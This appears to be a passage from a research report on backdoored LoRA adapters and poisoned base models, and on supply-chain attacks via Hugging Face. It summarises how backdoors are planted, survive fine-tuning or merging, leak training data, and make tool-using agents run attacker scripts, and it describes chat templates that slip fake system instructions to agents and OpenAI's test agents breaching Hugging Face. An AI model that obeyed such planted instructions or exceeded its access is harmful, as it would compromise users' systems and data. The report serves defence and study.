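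Real networks don't fully separate triggers from ordinary language. A trigger made of common words shares directions with the training text, and a change to an early layer alters what later layers receive. Full fine-tuning causes more of this disturbance than adapter training does, and sometimes breaks the backdoor as a side effect. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning when it trains on something new.

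The model can also label the triggered complaint correctly while the trigger weight is still 10. If training drives the complaint weight to −11, the clean evidence outweighs the trigger and the triggered complaint scores −1.

### Making a low-rank correction strong enough

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, base their account on this second possibility. They argue that LoRA leaves backdoors in place because its corrections are too weak and point in unhelpful directions, whereas earlier work blamed its low rank.

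They measure strength by the largest singular value of a matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch an input of length 1. Call this σ_pre for the frozen weights and σ_Δ for the correction BA. Let s stand for α/r, the factor that scales the correction. For a linear classifier, Luong and Chen derive a threshold above which the model labels a triggered input correctly:

s* = (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

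Here ρ_bd is the backdoor's push towards the attacker's label, as a fraction of the strongest push the frozen weights could give. ρ_cl is the corresponding fraction for the correction's push towards the right label on a clean input, and ρ_tr limits how much the trigger can change the correction's push. Up to a shared constant, the backdoor lowers the right label's lead by ρ_bd × σ_pre, and the correction raises it by at least s × (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_Δ. The threshold is the value of s at which these two amounts are equal, and it exists only if ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr.

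As a hypothetical example, suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.25, and the frozen weights are 20 times as strong as the correction. Then s* is 2 × 20 = 40. In the BERT experiments, α was 16 and r was 8, so s was only 2.

Luong and Chen define ρ_bd as the minimum strength of the backdoor, but the published proof mistakenly treats it as the maximum. The proof works if ρ_bd is the exact strength. Setting ρ_bd to 1, its largest possible value, gives a threshold that is always high enough.

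Consistent with this account, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre in layer after layer of BERT and RoBERTa. One reason may be that the adapter had little to learn, since a BERT model that Luong and Chen had poisoned using film reviews already scored 86% on customer reviews before any further training. They also multiplied the correction from a finished LoRA for LLaMA by increasingly large factors. The ASR stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, but at a factor of 128 clean accuracy fell too.

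The proposed remedy, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), makes three changes to LoRA. During training, it randomly switches off a tenth of the frozen weights so that the correction has to learn more of the task. It also penalises corrections that overlap with the main directions of the frozen weights, where the backdoor may lie. After training, it scales up the correction in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the frozen weights.

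| Base model | Trigger | SST-2, LoRA | SST-2, RoRA | Customer reviews, LoRA | Customer reviews, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare string | 99.7% | 7.5% | 92.6% | 2.7% |
| BERT | Fixed sentence | 100% | 10.5% | 84.2% | 1.5% |
| RoBERTa | Rare string | 99.7% | 6.5% | 99.9% | 7.3% |
| RoBERTa | Fixed sentence | 87.1% | 17.1% | 98.8% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA | Rare string | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 4.4% |
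| LLaMA | Fixed sentence | 100% | 11.9% | 100% | 10.2% |

These are large reductions in ASR, and clean accuracy mostly stayed within about two points of LoRA's. Training took at most 17% longer per step. RoRA worked less well on CoLA, where the fixed sentence still succeeded 60.1% of the time on BERT and 74.9% on RoBERTa. It did reduce the ASR for the rare string to about 5% on both models, which suggests that most of the original 100% there was due to the backdoor.

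The comparison somewhat favors RoRA, because Luong and Chen copied the LoRA results from Zhao and colleagues but reported the best of several runs for their own method. RoRA's results also depend on its settings. On LLaMA, switching off 5% of the frozen weights instead of 10% left an attack success rate of 54.1%. A user who didn't know the trigger could not tell that the setting had failed.

RoRA also depends on the user's task competing with the backdoor. In these experiments, both acted on the same two labels, so stronger evidence for the right label could outweigh the trigger. An adapter that summarises letters would not compete in this way with a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which studies hidden triggers for beneficial uses, found that later fine-tuning could preserve or weaken a planted behaviour, depending on the data. *Lazare, veni foras*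 (2026) cites a 2024 result from Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through additional safety training.

### Whether it is enough to test the base model first

A user could test the base model for backdoors before training anything. Ordinary tests are no better at finding a backdoor in a base model than in an adapter, but inspecting the weights may work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in a fine-tuned model's weights. With its rules fixed in advance, the method ranked the right token first in all 14 tests on ordinary backdoors. It missed some backdoors that the experimenters had designed to resist it, so a model that passes may still have a backdoor.

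A more basic difficulty is that the harmful behaviour may not exist yet. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made models that behave normally until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. The attacker doesn't need to know what data the user will choose. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.2 3B answered before and after full fine-tuning on four public datasets.

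| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the tampered model looked slightly safer than the ordinary one. After training on code, the tampered model answered 89.9% of harmful requests, while the ordinary model answered 42.7%. Because the same data causes safety drift even without an attacker, a user might well mistake the tampered model's behavior for ordinary drift.

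The same approach could make a model advertise a chosen brand. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, mentioned the brand in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning and 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the figure was only 0.6%, apparently because that data taught the model to answer without the advertisement. Li and colleagues note that such attacks weaken sharply when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour.

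The evidence for adapters is more reassuring. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the advertising version of Llama 3.2 1B inserted the brand much less often after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, although they describe their attack as robust to LoRA. After training on medical questions, the model inserted the brand in 43.6% of answers with full fine-tuning and 8.8% with LoRA. The figures were 26.1% and 3.6% for mathematics, and 12.7% and 0.2% for programming. Doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also cut the 43.6% rate for full fine-tuning on medical questions to 0.6%.

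LoRA therefore seems to protect against this attack for the same reason it fails to remove ordinary backdoors: it changes the base model less. This is only a guess based on one small model and one behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test models above 3 billion parameters. An attacker can also accept a low success rate if thousands of people download the model.

Their main advice is to test the model again after fine-tuning. The behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so an early check could catch it with little compute. They also suggest adding random noise to the base model's weights, or quantising them, to bring the behaviour out more quickly. Quantising means storing the weights with fewer bits, which people often do to save memory before training a LoRA.

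Quantisation can also trigger malicious behaviour. Li and colleagues describe an attack by Egashira and colleagues in which the released model behaves normally until the user quantises it. A sensible test would therefore use the final model, with the quantised base and the adapter together. This test could still miss dormant behaviour that also needs a keyword, a combination that Gloaguen and colleagues demonstrated.

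### Base models that expose the user's data

In the attacks described so far, the attacker wants to control the model's output. A tampered base model can also help an attacker recover the private data that a user later trains on.

Two papers from 2024 share the title *Privacy Backdoors*. In one, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. They found that tampering with the base model made this much easier, both for language models and CLIP, a model that connects images with text. If an attacker confirmed that a certain patient's letter was in a hospital's dataset, that alone could be a serious breach.

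Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, went further and reconstructed individual fine-tuning examples. They also tested differentially private training, which adds noise to limit how much any one record can change the result. Developers often accept a loose limit because known attacks recover much less than it allows. With a tampered base model, their attacks came close to the limit, so a loose limit is no longer safe.

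Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, object that Feng and Tramèr's method needs more access to the finished model than an outsider would normally have. In their scenario, the provider of the base model can only send prompts to the user's finished model and read its answers. They tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 query-response pairs from a general or a financial dataset. The attack targeted the queries.

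Without knowing anything about the user's dataset beforehand, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. When the attacker knew the opening words of the queries, the figure reached 94.9% on the 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally leaked more. The tampering did not reduce general performance. Untampered models also leak some queries. In one comparison on Qwen 2.5 7B, the attacker recovered 39.6% of the queries from the tampered model and 9.1% from the untampered one.

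For the attack to work, the attacker must prepare the base model before release, recognise the finished model later, and collect thousands of answers from it. The user's software must also train the model to predict the queries as well as the responses. Zhang and colleagues say that this was the default in several popular tools, including Hugging Face's TRL. By their explanation, training only on the responses should remove much of the risk, because the model would have less reason to memorise the queries.

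Zhang and colleagues tried other defences with little success. Asking the finished model for its training data exposed some tampered models, but only when the question resembled the attacker's secret request. Longer training could make the leak worse. Differential privacy reduced the leak but substantially lowered performance. They report that the attack also works when the user trains with LoRA, so freezing the base weights does not protect against it.

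### Which defences fail, and what a user can check

A poisoned base model defeats many defences without any sign that they have failed. Data filters and checks on the adapter's weight statistics find nothing, because the fine-tuning data is clean and the adapter was trained honestly. Comparing the base with the adapted model will show no change if both have the same backdoor. Repair methods that pull an adapter back towards its base may restore the behaviour that the user wanted to remove. PSIM and RoRA don't need a clean base, but the evidence for both comes from tests on classifiers.

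The most useful precautions come before training. The user can start by downloading the base model from the original developer's account instead of accepting whichever copy an adapter's configuration file specifies. A familiar model name on an unknown account is weak evidence of where the weights came from.

The user can then compare the file's hash with the developer's. A match shows that the two files are the same, provided the developer's hash came from somewhere the attacker couldn't edit. If the hash is on the same page as the file, someone who takes over the account can replace both. A digital signature can help if the user has a reliable way to know whose signature it should be.

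When there is no published hash, the user can subtract the weights from those of a copy from another source. If both are labelled as the same release in the same format, every difference should be zero. The second copy has to be independent, because two accounts may have re-uploaded the same tampered file. Quantised copies are harder to check, since rounding changes nearly every weight and could mask deliberate changes. Downloading the original weights and quantising them oneself is safer.

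A model that someone has openly fine-tuned is expected to differ from the original, so a difference does not prove tampering. The user has to either trust whoever fine-tuned it or test for behaviour that may be dormant.

Lelle trusted the base model because its hashes could be compared. That check protects against a third party altering a copy, but not against a dishonest developer. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is the original provider, so every hash would match.

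## A malicious adapter that does its advertised job

A user can download the genuine base model, check its hash, and still get a backdoor from the adapter. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that an attacker can get people to install such an adapter by hiding the backdoor in one that is good at something. People have little reason to try a stranger's complete language model when Meta and Alibaba give theirs away. They try strangers' adapters more readily because each one is small and offers a skill that the base model lacks.

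### A coding adapter with a hidden preference

An earlier version of the same study, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), had already shown that a backdoor and a useful skill can coexist in one adapter. The researchers put backdoors into two adapters for Llama 2 7B, one for programming and one for mathematics. One backdoor made the model mention Amazon when someone asked about OpenAI. It did so in 85% of replies to such questions with the backdoored coding adapter, compared with 0% with the clean one.

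The coding skill was almost unchanged. On a set of short programming problems, Llama 2 scored 17.4% without an adapter, 19.8% with the clean adapter and 19.4% with the backdoored one. The result was similar for the mathematics adapter, where the Amazon rate rose from 0% to 92.5% while the score on a mathematics test fell from 30.2% to 29.9%.

Another backdoor made answers about Joe Biden negative, cutting the coding adapter's average positivity score from 73 to 30 on a 0-to-100 scale. The backdoored adapter scored 22.0% on the programming problems, so anyone comparing the two adapters on programming performance would have picked the backdoored one.

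All the Amazon rates in the study are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test set had about 40 questions. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but a rise from 0% to 85% is far too large to be noise.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also looked for the part of the adapter that held the backdoor. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which draws on other words in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Removing the feed-forward corrections from the mathematics adapter cut the Amazon rate from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the mathematics score. Removing any one attention correction left the rate at 75% or more. In a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that removing the feed-forward corrections cut the success rate of a backdoor for abusive replies from 100% to 0%.

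Two common accidents, combining a bad adapter with a clean one and attaching it to the wrong base model, weakened the backdoors but did not remove them. Combining the bad mathematics adapter with a clean coding adapter still gave an Amazon rate of 80%, and combining the bad coding adapter with a clean mathematics adapter gave 55%. On Llama 2 Chat, a related model with different weights, the mathematics adapter produced the phrase in 60% of replies and the coding adapter in 15%. Users can make the second mistake unknowingly because many public adapters carry the wrong base-model label.

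### One backdoor for many task adapters

Training a separate malicious adapter for every skill would be slow. *LoRATK* tests a cheaper approach, in which the attacker trains a backdoor adapter once and merges it with task adapters that other people have made. The result is still a small adapter file, and a layer that uses it computes

h = W0x + s1B1A1x + s2B2A2x

where B1A1 supplies the skill, B2A2 supplies the backdoor, and s1 and s2 are their scaling factors. If B2A2x is close to zero for ordinary inputs and large when the trigger is present, the user gets the skill nearly all the time and the attacker gets the backdoor when it matters. Real corrections don't separate so neatly, and these two had never been trained together, so whether both would survive was a question for experiment.

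Liu, Zhong and colleagues trained 15 task adapters for each of two base models, covering three subjects and five choices of which matrices to adapt. They merged each adapter with backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests, abuse the user, or refuse ordinary requests. The backdoor adapters were trained without the task data. The table gives averages for the version that uses a single backdoor adapter.

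| Base model | Subject | Score, clean adapter | Score, after merging | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Common sense | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Programming | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Common sense | 86.2% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Programming | 34.3% | 19.7% | 98.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Medicine | 60.0% | 53.3% | 98.7% |

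The backdoor usually survived better than the skill. Programming scores fell most, by a fifth on Llama and over two fifths on Mistral. Another version scored higher on programming with Mistral, at 26.3%, but its attack success rate (ASR) on common sense was only 72.6%. The two models' results aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama tests used one of three triggers at a time and the Mistral tests used all three together.

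The averages also hide some failures. One Llama adapter modified only the query and key matrices, two of the four in each attention layer. Adding the refusal backdoor cut its common-sense score from 86.7% to 57.6%. That is below the 70.4% Llama scored with no adapter, so a user would quickly abandon the adapter. An adapter that modified the query and value matrices lost less than one point. An attacker can run the same tests and publish only the combinations that work.

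In a smaller test, the task adapter imitated a television character. Merging lowered its role-play score only slightly, from 26.8 to 26.2, and the backdoor worked 96.4% of the time. Partial triggers set off the abuse and refusal backdoors only about 4% of the time, so a user who entered only part of the trigger would usually see nothing odd.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues tried a few countermeasures, including merging in another adapter trained for safe behaviour. This lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 90.6% on the medical adapters and to 98.5% on the programming ones. A repository could also flag adapters that modify an unusual set of matrices, which would catch some of the merged files. But a version that modifies a common set worked about as well on Llama, so this check would stop only a careless attacker.

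The main weakness of the evidence is that the experimenters made the task adapters themselves and ran each experiment once. Adapters from strangers vary more in their training data, settings and quality.

### Tampered copies of public adapters

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses third-party adapters. In its scenario, the attacker downloads a popular adapter, adds a backdoor while preserving the adapter's skill and layout, and publishes the altered copy. The attacker has the adapter's weights, configuration file and documentation, but not its training data.

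That last condition matters because the data is usually unavailable. Chen and colleagues found that only 35 of 311 public adapters had fully public training data. The other 276 used private data, or a public dataset modified with code that wasn't released. If attackers needed the original data, most adapters would be hard to copy convincingly. Chen and colleagues used synthetic examples instead, and their attack worked to some extent on all six adapters they tried.

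The table includes the false trigger rate (FTR), the share of inputs without the full trigger that still produce the attacker's behaviour. The performance measure differs from row to row. Higher is better except for the Russian news adapter, which is measured by perplexity, and lower perplexity means the model predicts text more accurately.

| What the adapter does | What the backdoor does | Performance, original | Performance, copy | ASR | FTR |
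|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges whether chatbot replies are safe | Passes harmful replies as safe | 93.1% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| General chat | Attacks a politician | 0.830 | 0.816 | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Masks personal details | Leaves them visible | 95.7% | 96.3% | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| Answers medical questions | Recommends a certain brand | 0.649 | 0.643 | 67.1% | 33.8% |
| Writes satirical Russian news | Produces a fixed sentence | 2.33 | 2.17 | 94.0% | 13.8% |
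| Writes database queries | Writes a command to delete a table | 93.6% | 93.1% | 94.5% | 25.8% |

Performance hardly changed, and three of the copies scored better than the originals. Chen and colleagues attribute some of this to the synthetic examples, which gave the adapter extra training on its task.

The safety judge's false trigger rate (FTR) of 6.8% is close to the 4.7% that the original adapter scored on the same test, but the chat adapter showed the attacker's behaviour on about a third of the test inputs without the trigger. Those inputs were altered versions of the trigger questions, for instance with the politician replaced, so the rate in everyday use would probably be much lower. Even so, a user who asked about several public figures might notice that something was wrong. A stronger version of the attack raised the chat adapter's ASR to 93.9% but also raised its FTR to 74.9%,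 making the backdoor more reliable but easier to notice.

Deleting the feed-forward corrections from every downloaded adapter is not a reliable defense, even though the backdoors in *LoRATK* lay mainly in those corrections. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the safety judge, the masking adapter and the medical adapter had no feed-forward corrections, and their copies still had attack success rates between 67% and 82%.

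There is also some evidence that merging works less well outside the conditions of *LoRATK*. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler attack that just added a backdoor adapter to each of the first four public adapters, and its ASR ranged from 21% to 64%. The comparison isn't conclusive, because this attack was a rival to their own method and the backdoors were different. Still, I would not assume that the ASR of 96% or more on Llama applies to any given adapter on Hugging Face.

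Even an honest author who read every training example and used the genuine base model can't protect the user here, because the tampering happened after training. The user has to trust whoever published the file and anyone who altered it on the way. The original author's reputation also helps the attacker, because the attacker can quote the original's test results on the copy's page and a user who repeats the tests will get similar numbers.

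A user who knows which file is the original can detect the change by comparing its hash with the copy's. But if the copy's page describes it as an improved version, the user will expect the hashes to differ.

### When the model can use tools

The harm from a backdoor depends on what the model can do. A backdoored adapter in a chatbot can mislead the user, but if software carries out the model's instructions, the adapter can affect the whole computer.

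Dong, Xue and colleagues tested this in *The Philosopher's Stone* (2025) with LLaMA 33B, an older Meta model, connected to a command line. When asked to install a common code editor, the backdoored model was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's address instead. They used a harmless script in place of malware.

The test used 100 rewordings of the request, since a real user wouldn't type the exact phrase from training. In the attacker's best case, 99% of the model's responses contained the attacker's download instruction, and 86% ran the script. None of 100 unrelated commands triggered the attack. The result depended heavily on the training settings, and two other adapters made with the same method ran the script only 28% and 23% of the time.

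In a second test, the model had access to email, and the goal was to make it send a phishing link to a chosen person. The method that had reached 86% on the command line failed here, but ordinary training on poisoned data made the link appear in up to 63% of responses. Dong and colleagues suspect that the longer instructions for the email tool interfered with their method.

These experiments are small and the model is old, but the problem doesn't depend on either. An adapter runs with whatever permissions the operator has given the model. An operator can limit the damage by running commands in an isolated environment or requiring approval for each one. However, a person who has just asked for an installation may well approve a harmful command that looks like part of it.

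### The same problem in image models

Adapters are also popular for image generation, where they add a style or a character. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes MasqLoRA, an attack on text-to-image models. The attacker trains an adapter on a few examples, each pairing a trigger word with a target image, without changing the base model. When a prompt contains the trigger word, the model produces the target image.

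*When LoRA Betrays* reports an attack success rate of 99.8%, and normal behaviour without the trigger. This is higher than any rate for the tampered language adapters, but the tasks are different. MasqLoRA links a word to a predetermined picture in an adapter made for the purpose, while Chen and colleagues had to preserve an adapter made by someone else and often needed the model to write a new harmful answer each time. The result shows that the threat isn't limited to text. A service that offers hundreds of image adapters has the same difficulty knowing what each one contains.

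### Why test scores and download counts don't help

As with the film-review classifier, a benchmark can't reveal a backdoor unless some of its questions contain the trigger, and adding more questions of the same kind rarely helps. If the trigger occurs in one request out of 10,000, a tester who tries 500 random requests has a 4.9% chance of seeing it. A service that handles 100,000 requests a day would receive it about ten times in that day.

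A low score can be a clue that an adapter is malicious, as with the merged programming adapters, but many benign adapters also score poorly. A competent attacker will have checked the score before publishing, so a high one doesn't show that the adapter is safe.

Download counts have a similar flaw. They record how often people or programs fetched a file, and most of those people will never have typed the trigger. Someone who did might see a strange answer and put it down to the model's usual mistakes. Popularity would be mild evidence of safety if the trigger were a common topic and users reported strange answers, but an outsider doesn't know the trigger and so can't tell how common it is. Popular adapters are also the most worth copying, and Chen and colleagues chose their targets partly for that reason.

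Specialised detectors check the weights or the model's internal activity instead, but the one Sun and colleagues built caught none of the first four tampered copies.

### How realistic the attack is

These attacks do harm only if someone chooses the malicious adapter and the trigger occurs while they are using it.

Getting people to download a malicious adapter is harder than some of the papers imply. Many models on Hugging Face attract few downloads, and a new adapter from an unknown account will probably attract few too. The attacker also has to keep the adapter good at its advertised job. *JailbreakLoRA* argues that this is still hard across several tasks, because the attack and the useful skills interfere with each other during training. The loss of programming skill reported in *LoRATK* fits that argument.

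However, an attacker can fail many times and still succeed. Merging makes it easy to publish many adapters, and copying a well-known one attracts people already looking for it. An attacker targeting one company needs only one download. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker could promote the adapter on social media. They trained the adapters for their tool experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

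Whether the trigger will occur depends on who writes the input. If the model is a private chatbot, the user has to type the trigger, so the attacker needs a phrase or topic that comes up naturally, perhaps a request to install a popular program. One of the triggers in *LoRATK* was a made-up word that nobody would type by accident, so the high success rates there are evidence that backdoors survive merging, but little evidence of how often users would activate them. An attacker can make the trigger more likely to occur by using the adapter's page to recommend wording that includes it, or by planting it in a document that the user will give to the model.

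The trigger is much less of an obstacle when outsiders supply the input. Someone who wants to get harmful text past a safety judge can include the trigger in the text, as they could with Lelle's prompt-injection classifier. They don't have to wait for a user to enter it, and they can pick a phrase so rare that nobody else is likely to discover it. Adapters that act as filters therefore seem the most worrying, even though they may output only a single label.

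There is little evidence about how often malicious adapters of this kind are used in practice. Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and, on its recommendation, searched a vulnerability platform for reports of such adapters, but found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but victims of a backdoor that works as intended would notice little to report.

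## The repository: tampered files, impersonated publishers and signatures

Attackers put malicious files on public repositories. In the cases that researchers documented in 2026, the danger came from programs and instructions packaged with a model, and nobody reported a backdoor in the weights. These cases concern supply-chain integrity, which means that users load what an honest producer made, with nothing harmful added on the way. They involved complete models, but people get adapters from the same site and load them with much of the same software.

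### A fake release at the top of the rankings

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer identified a fake version on Hugging Face, under the account Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation, and added an instruction to run a setup program. On Windows, that program installed malware that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

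The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strongest for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts that left them had names matching one of two auto-generated patterns. There is no similar breakdown for the downloads, so it is unclear how many real people downloaded the files or ran the program.

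Users who relied on popularity assumed that a busy page with a familiar description belonged to the publisher they knew. The attacker could copy the description and fake the popularity, and a high ranking would then attract real visitors. The account name was a better clue, since OpenAI published its own release under "openai".

The setup program fetched its commands from another website, so the attacker could change what the program did without editing the repository. An earlier scan therefore could not show what the program currently did, even if the repository's files had not changed. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same program. The attacker had uploaded them on 24 April and given one a name that presented it as a merged model.

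Another campaign, in late November, shows how easily attackers can fake popularity. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports findings by JFrog, a software security company. The attackers created 3,501 pages on Hugging Face under 175 accounts to lead people to malware. On GitHub, their accounts gave each other about 340,000 stars. Most of the Hugging Face accounts dated from the previous year, so an account's age was also a poor guide to its trustworthiness.

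### When the check and the load see different files

A model repository can include Python code for models that need steps the standard software lacks. That code could do anything on the user's computer, so Hugging Face's software is supposed to run it only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) reported ways around this setting in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio.

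Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. It first downloaded the files, checked them for custom code, and stopped if it found any while the setting that allows it was off. It then read the downloaded files again and decided which code to run. Only the download stage enforced the setting, so custom code that the check missed but the second stage found would run without permission.

One flaw was that the check and the loader used different file-name rules to recognise custom code. A file with one particular name passed the check, but the loader treated it as code. The model could still work normally afterwards, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

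Another flaw was that the download stage fetched the configuration file in one request and everything else in a second. Unless the user specified a version, each request returned the newest one, so a publisher who changed the repository between the requests could get code past the check. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds. If 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, a single change has about a 1 in 29 chance of catching someone in that gap. The flaw was therefore of little use for targeting a particular person, but an attacker with a popular repository could try repeatedly.

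Another researcher reported three more variants with the same cause. For instance, the check searched the wrong repository when a user combined a model from one repository with code from another, and it didn't run when a user loaded a model from a local folder.

Hugging Face fixed the diffusers flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, six weeks after Zaban and Shani's report. The new version checks the setting at the point where the library loads the code. GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, lists the exploitation status of the timing flaw as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that researchers had shown an attack was possible. The entry records no real attack.

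The flaws affect people who use image adapters because they must first load a base model, usually through this library. A user might carefully examine a stranger's adapter and then load a base model from a repository that runs code on their computer.

Zaban and Shani also reported a related flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. After a user had read a repository's code and given permission to run it, some parts of the library could fetch a newer version of the code than the one present when loading began. The library printed a warning but ran the new code anyway. A reputable publisher, or someone who had taken over the publisher's account, could use this to run code the user had never seen.

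The Hacker News reports that the diffusers maintainers recommended precautions for users who couldn't upgrade immediately, such as loading only from audited sources and checking a local copy for unexpected Python files before using it.

### Five models in three million, two of them changed after upload

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two publishers, with 2,428 total downloads as of 27 November. All five used GGUF, a file format people often use to run language models on their own computers.

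Both publishers tampered with the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template adds markers to separate the speakers and any standing instructions. Because the user sees the conversation but not the finished text, a malicious template can add an instruction without the user noticing.

In three of the models, the template checked the user's message for a trigger phrase. If it was there, the template added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. This is a backdoor in the sense used for adapters, but the trigger is in the template, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the weights, and a detector that examines only weights won't find it.

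The other two models came from an account called Mir2k, which advertised them as uncensored. Each file contained a Windows program that could give an attacker remote control of a computer. The program was stored past the point where model-loading software stops reading. On 26 November, Mir2k changed both templates so that each model began every answer with a command. Chatting with the model was harmless unless the user copied and ran the command, which started the hidden program.

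HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of a Japanese news report, dates the uploads to 14 and 16 November. For at least ten days after upload, anyone who tested the models by chatting with them would have seen ordinary answers. An organisation that approved one of the models on 20 November and kept fetching the latest version would have received the malicious template on 26 November.

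Press accounts differ on whether the files were harmless at first. The Hong Kong journalist 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, describes them as completely clean before the update. Düzgün, whose account is the original one, reports that Mir2k uploaded the models with the malware already inside. If the malware was there from the start, a scan of the whole file could have caught it on the day of the upload, but a test of the model's answers could not.

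The "2400+ Victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is an overstatement because, as the report notes, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Many of the Mir2k downloads probably came before the templates changed, and a user still had to run the command. 黃 gives a later figure, also for downloads rather than victims, of 2,807 by 29 November, when Hugging Face removed all five repositories.

The finding of five malicious models comes from a single security project, Malspark, which also publishes the tool for detecting such files. Hugging Face's decision to remove the models gives the finding some support, but the scan looked for particular kinds of tampering and may have missed other malicious models. Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, has reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models out of more than four million, according to The Next Web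 (2026). That is more than 1% of models, compared with about one in 650,000 in Düzgün's scan. Much of the gap probably reflects what each counted, because a suspicious file may result from carelessness rather than malice.

### The files that come with an adapter

An adapter's repository needs only the weights and a configuration file, but training software often saves other files beside them.

| File | What it normally does | What someone could change by editing it |
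|---|---|---|
| Adapter weights | Store the matrices A and B | The model's behaviour |
| Adapter configuration | Names the base model and gives the rank and scaling | Which base model the software loads |
| Tokenizer files and chat template | Turn a conversation into the text the model reads | The instructions that reach the model |
| Python code | Handles steps the standard software lacks | What happens on the user's computer |
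| Description page | Explains how to use the adapter | Which programs the user decides to run |

Düzgün points out that models in the safetensors and PyTorch formats keep the chat template in a separate file, so malicious templates can affect them too. An adapter can also come with a malicious template, which takes effect if the user's software loads it instead of the base model's. In that case, switching off the adapter's weights will not by itself remove the hidden instructions.

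Hiding a program at the end of the weights is harder with adapters because most use the safetensors format, and the safetensors software rejects a file that contains anything beyond the weights it declares. Adapters converted to GGUF don't have this protection.

The configuration file also needs checking, because someone who gains control of an honest author's account could change the base model it names to a poisoned one. The hash of the adapter's weights would still match, so a user who compared only that hash would miss the change.

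Reading these files on the website may not be enough, so users should inspect the copies they download. Pillar Security (2025), a company that sells AI security products, reported that an attacker could make Hugging Face display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. The company reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and the developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. By the company's account, neither considered it a direct vulnerability in their platform, and both left users to vet the models.

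### Trusting the host

All of this assumes that the site delivers what the publisher uploaded. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's own systems through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, adds that the agents gained write access to some source code, but that the company found no unauthorised changes. At that point no outside investigator had publicly confirmed the findings. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* stresses that finding no changes does not show that the agents were unable to make them. Users still have to trust the host, because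 an intruder with enough access could replace both a file and its displayed hash. Nvidia's purchase of the site, which Nvidia confirmed in September, does not change how much users depend on the host.

### How signing works

A digital signature gives users a way to check a file without relying on the site that delivered it. For an adapter, the process has six steps:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file. With the common SHA-256 method, each hash is a code of 64 characters. Changing one number in the weights or one letter in the chat template produces a completely different code.
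2. The publisher puts the file names and hashes in a list, m, and signs it with a secret number called a private key: s = Sign(private key, m).
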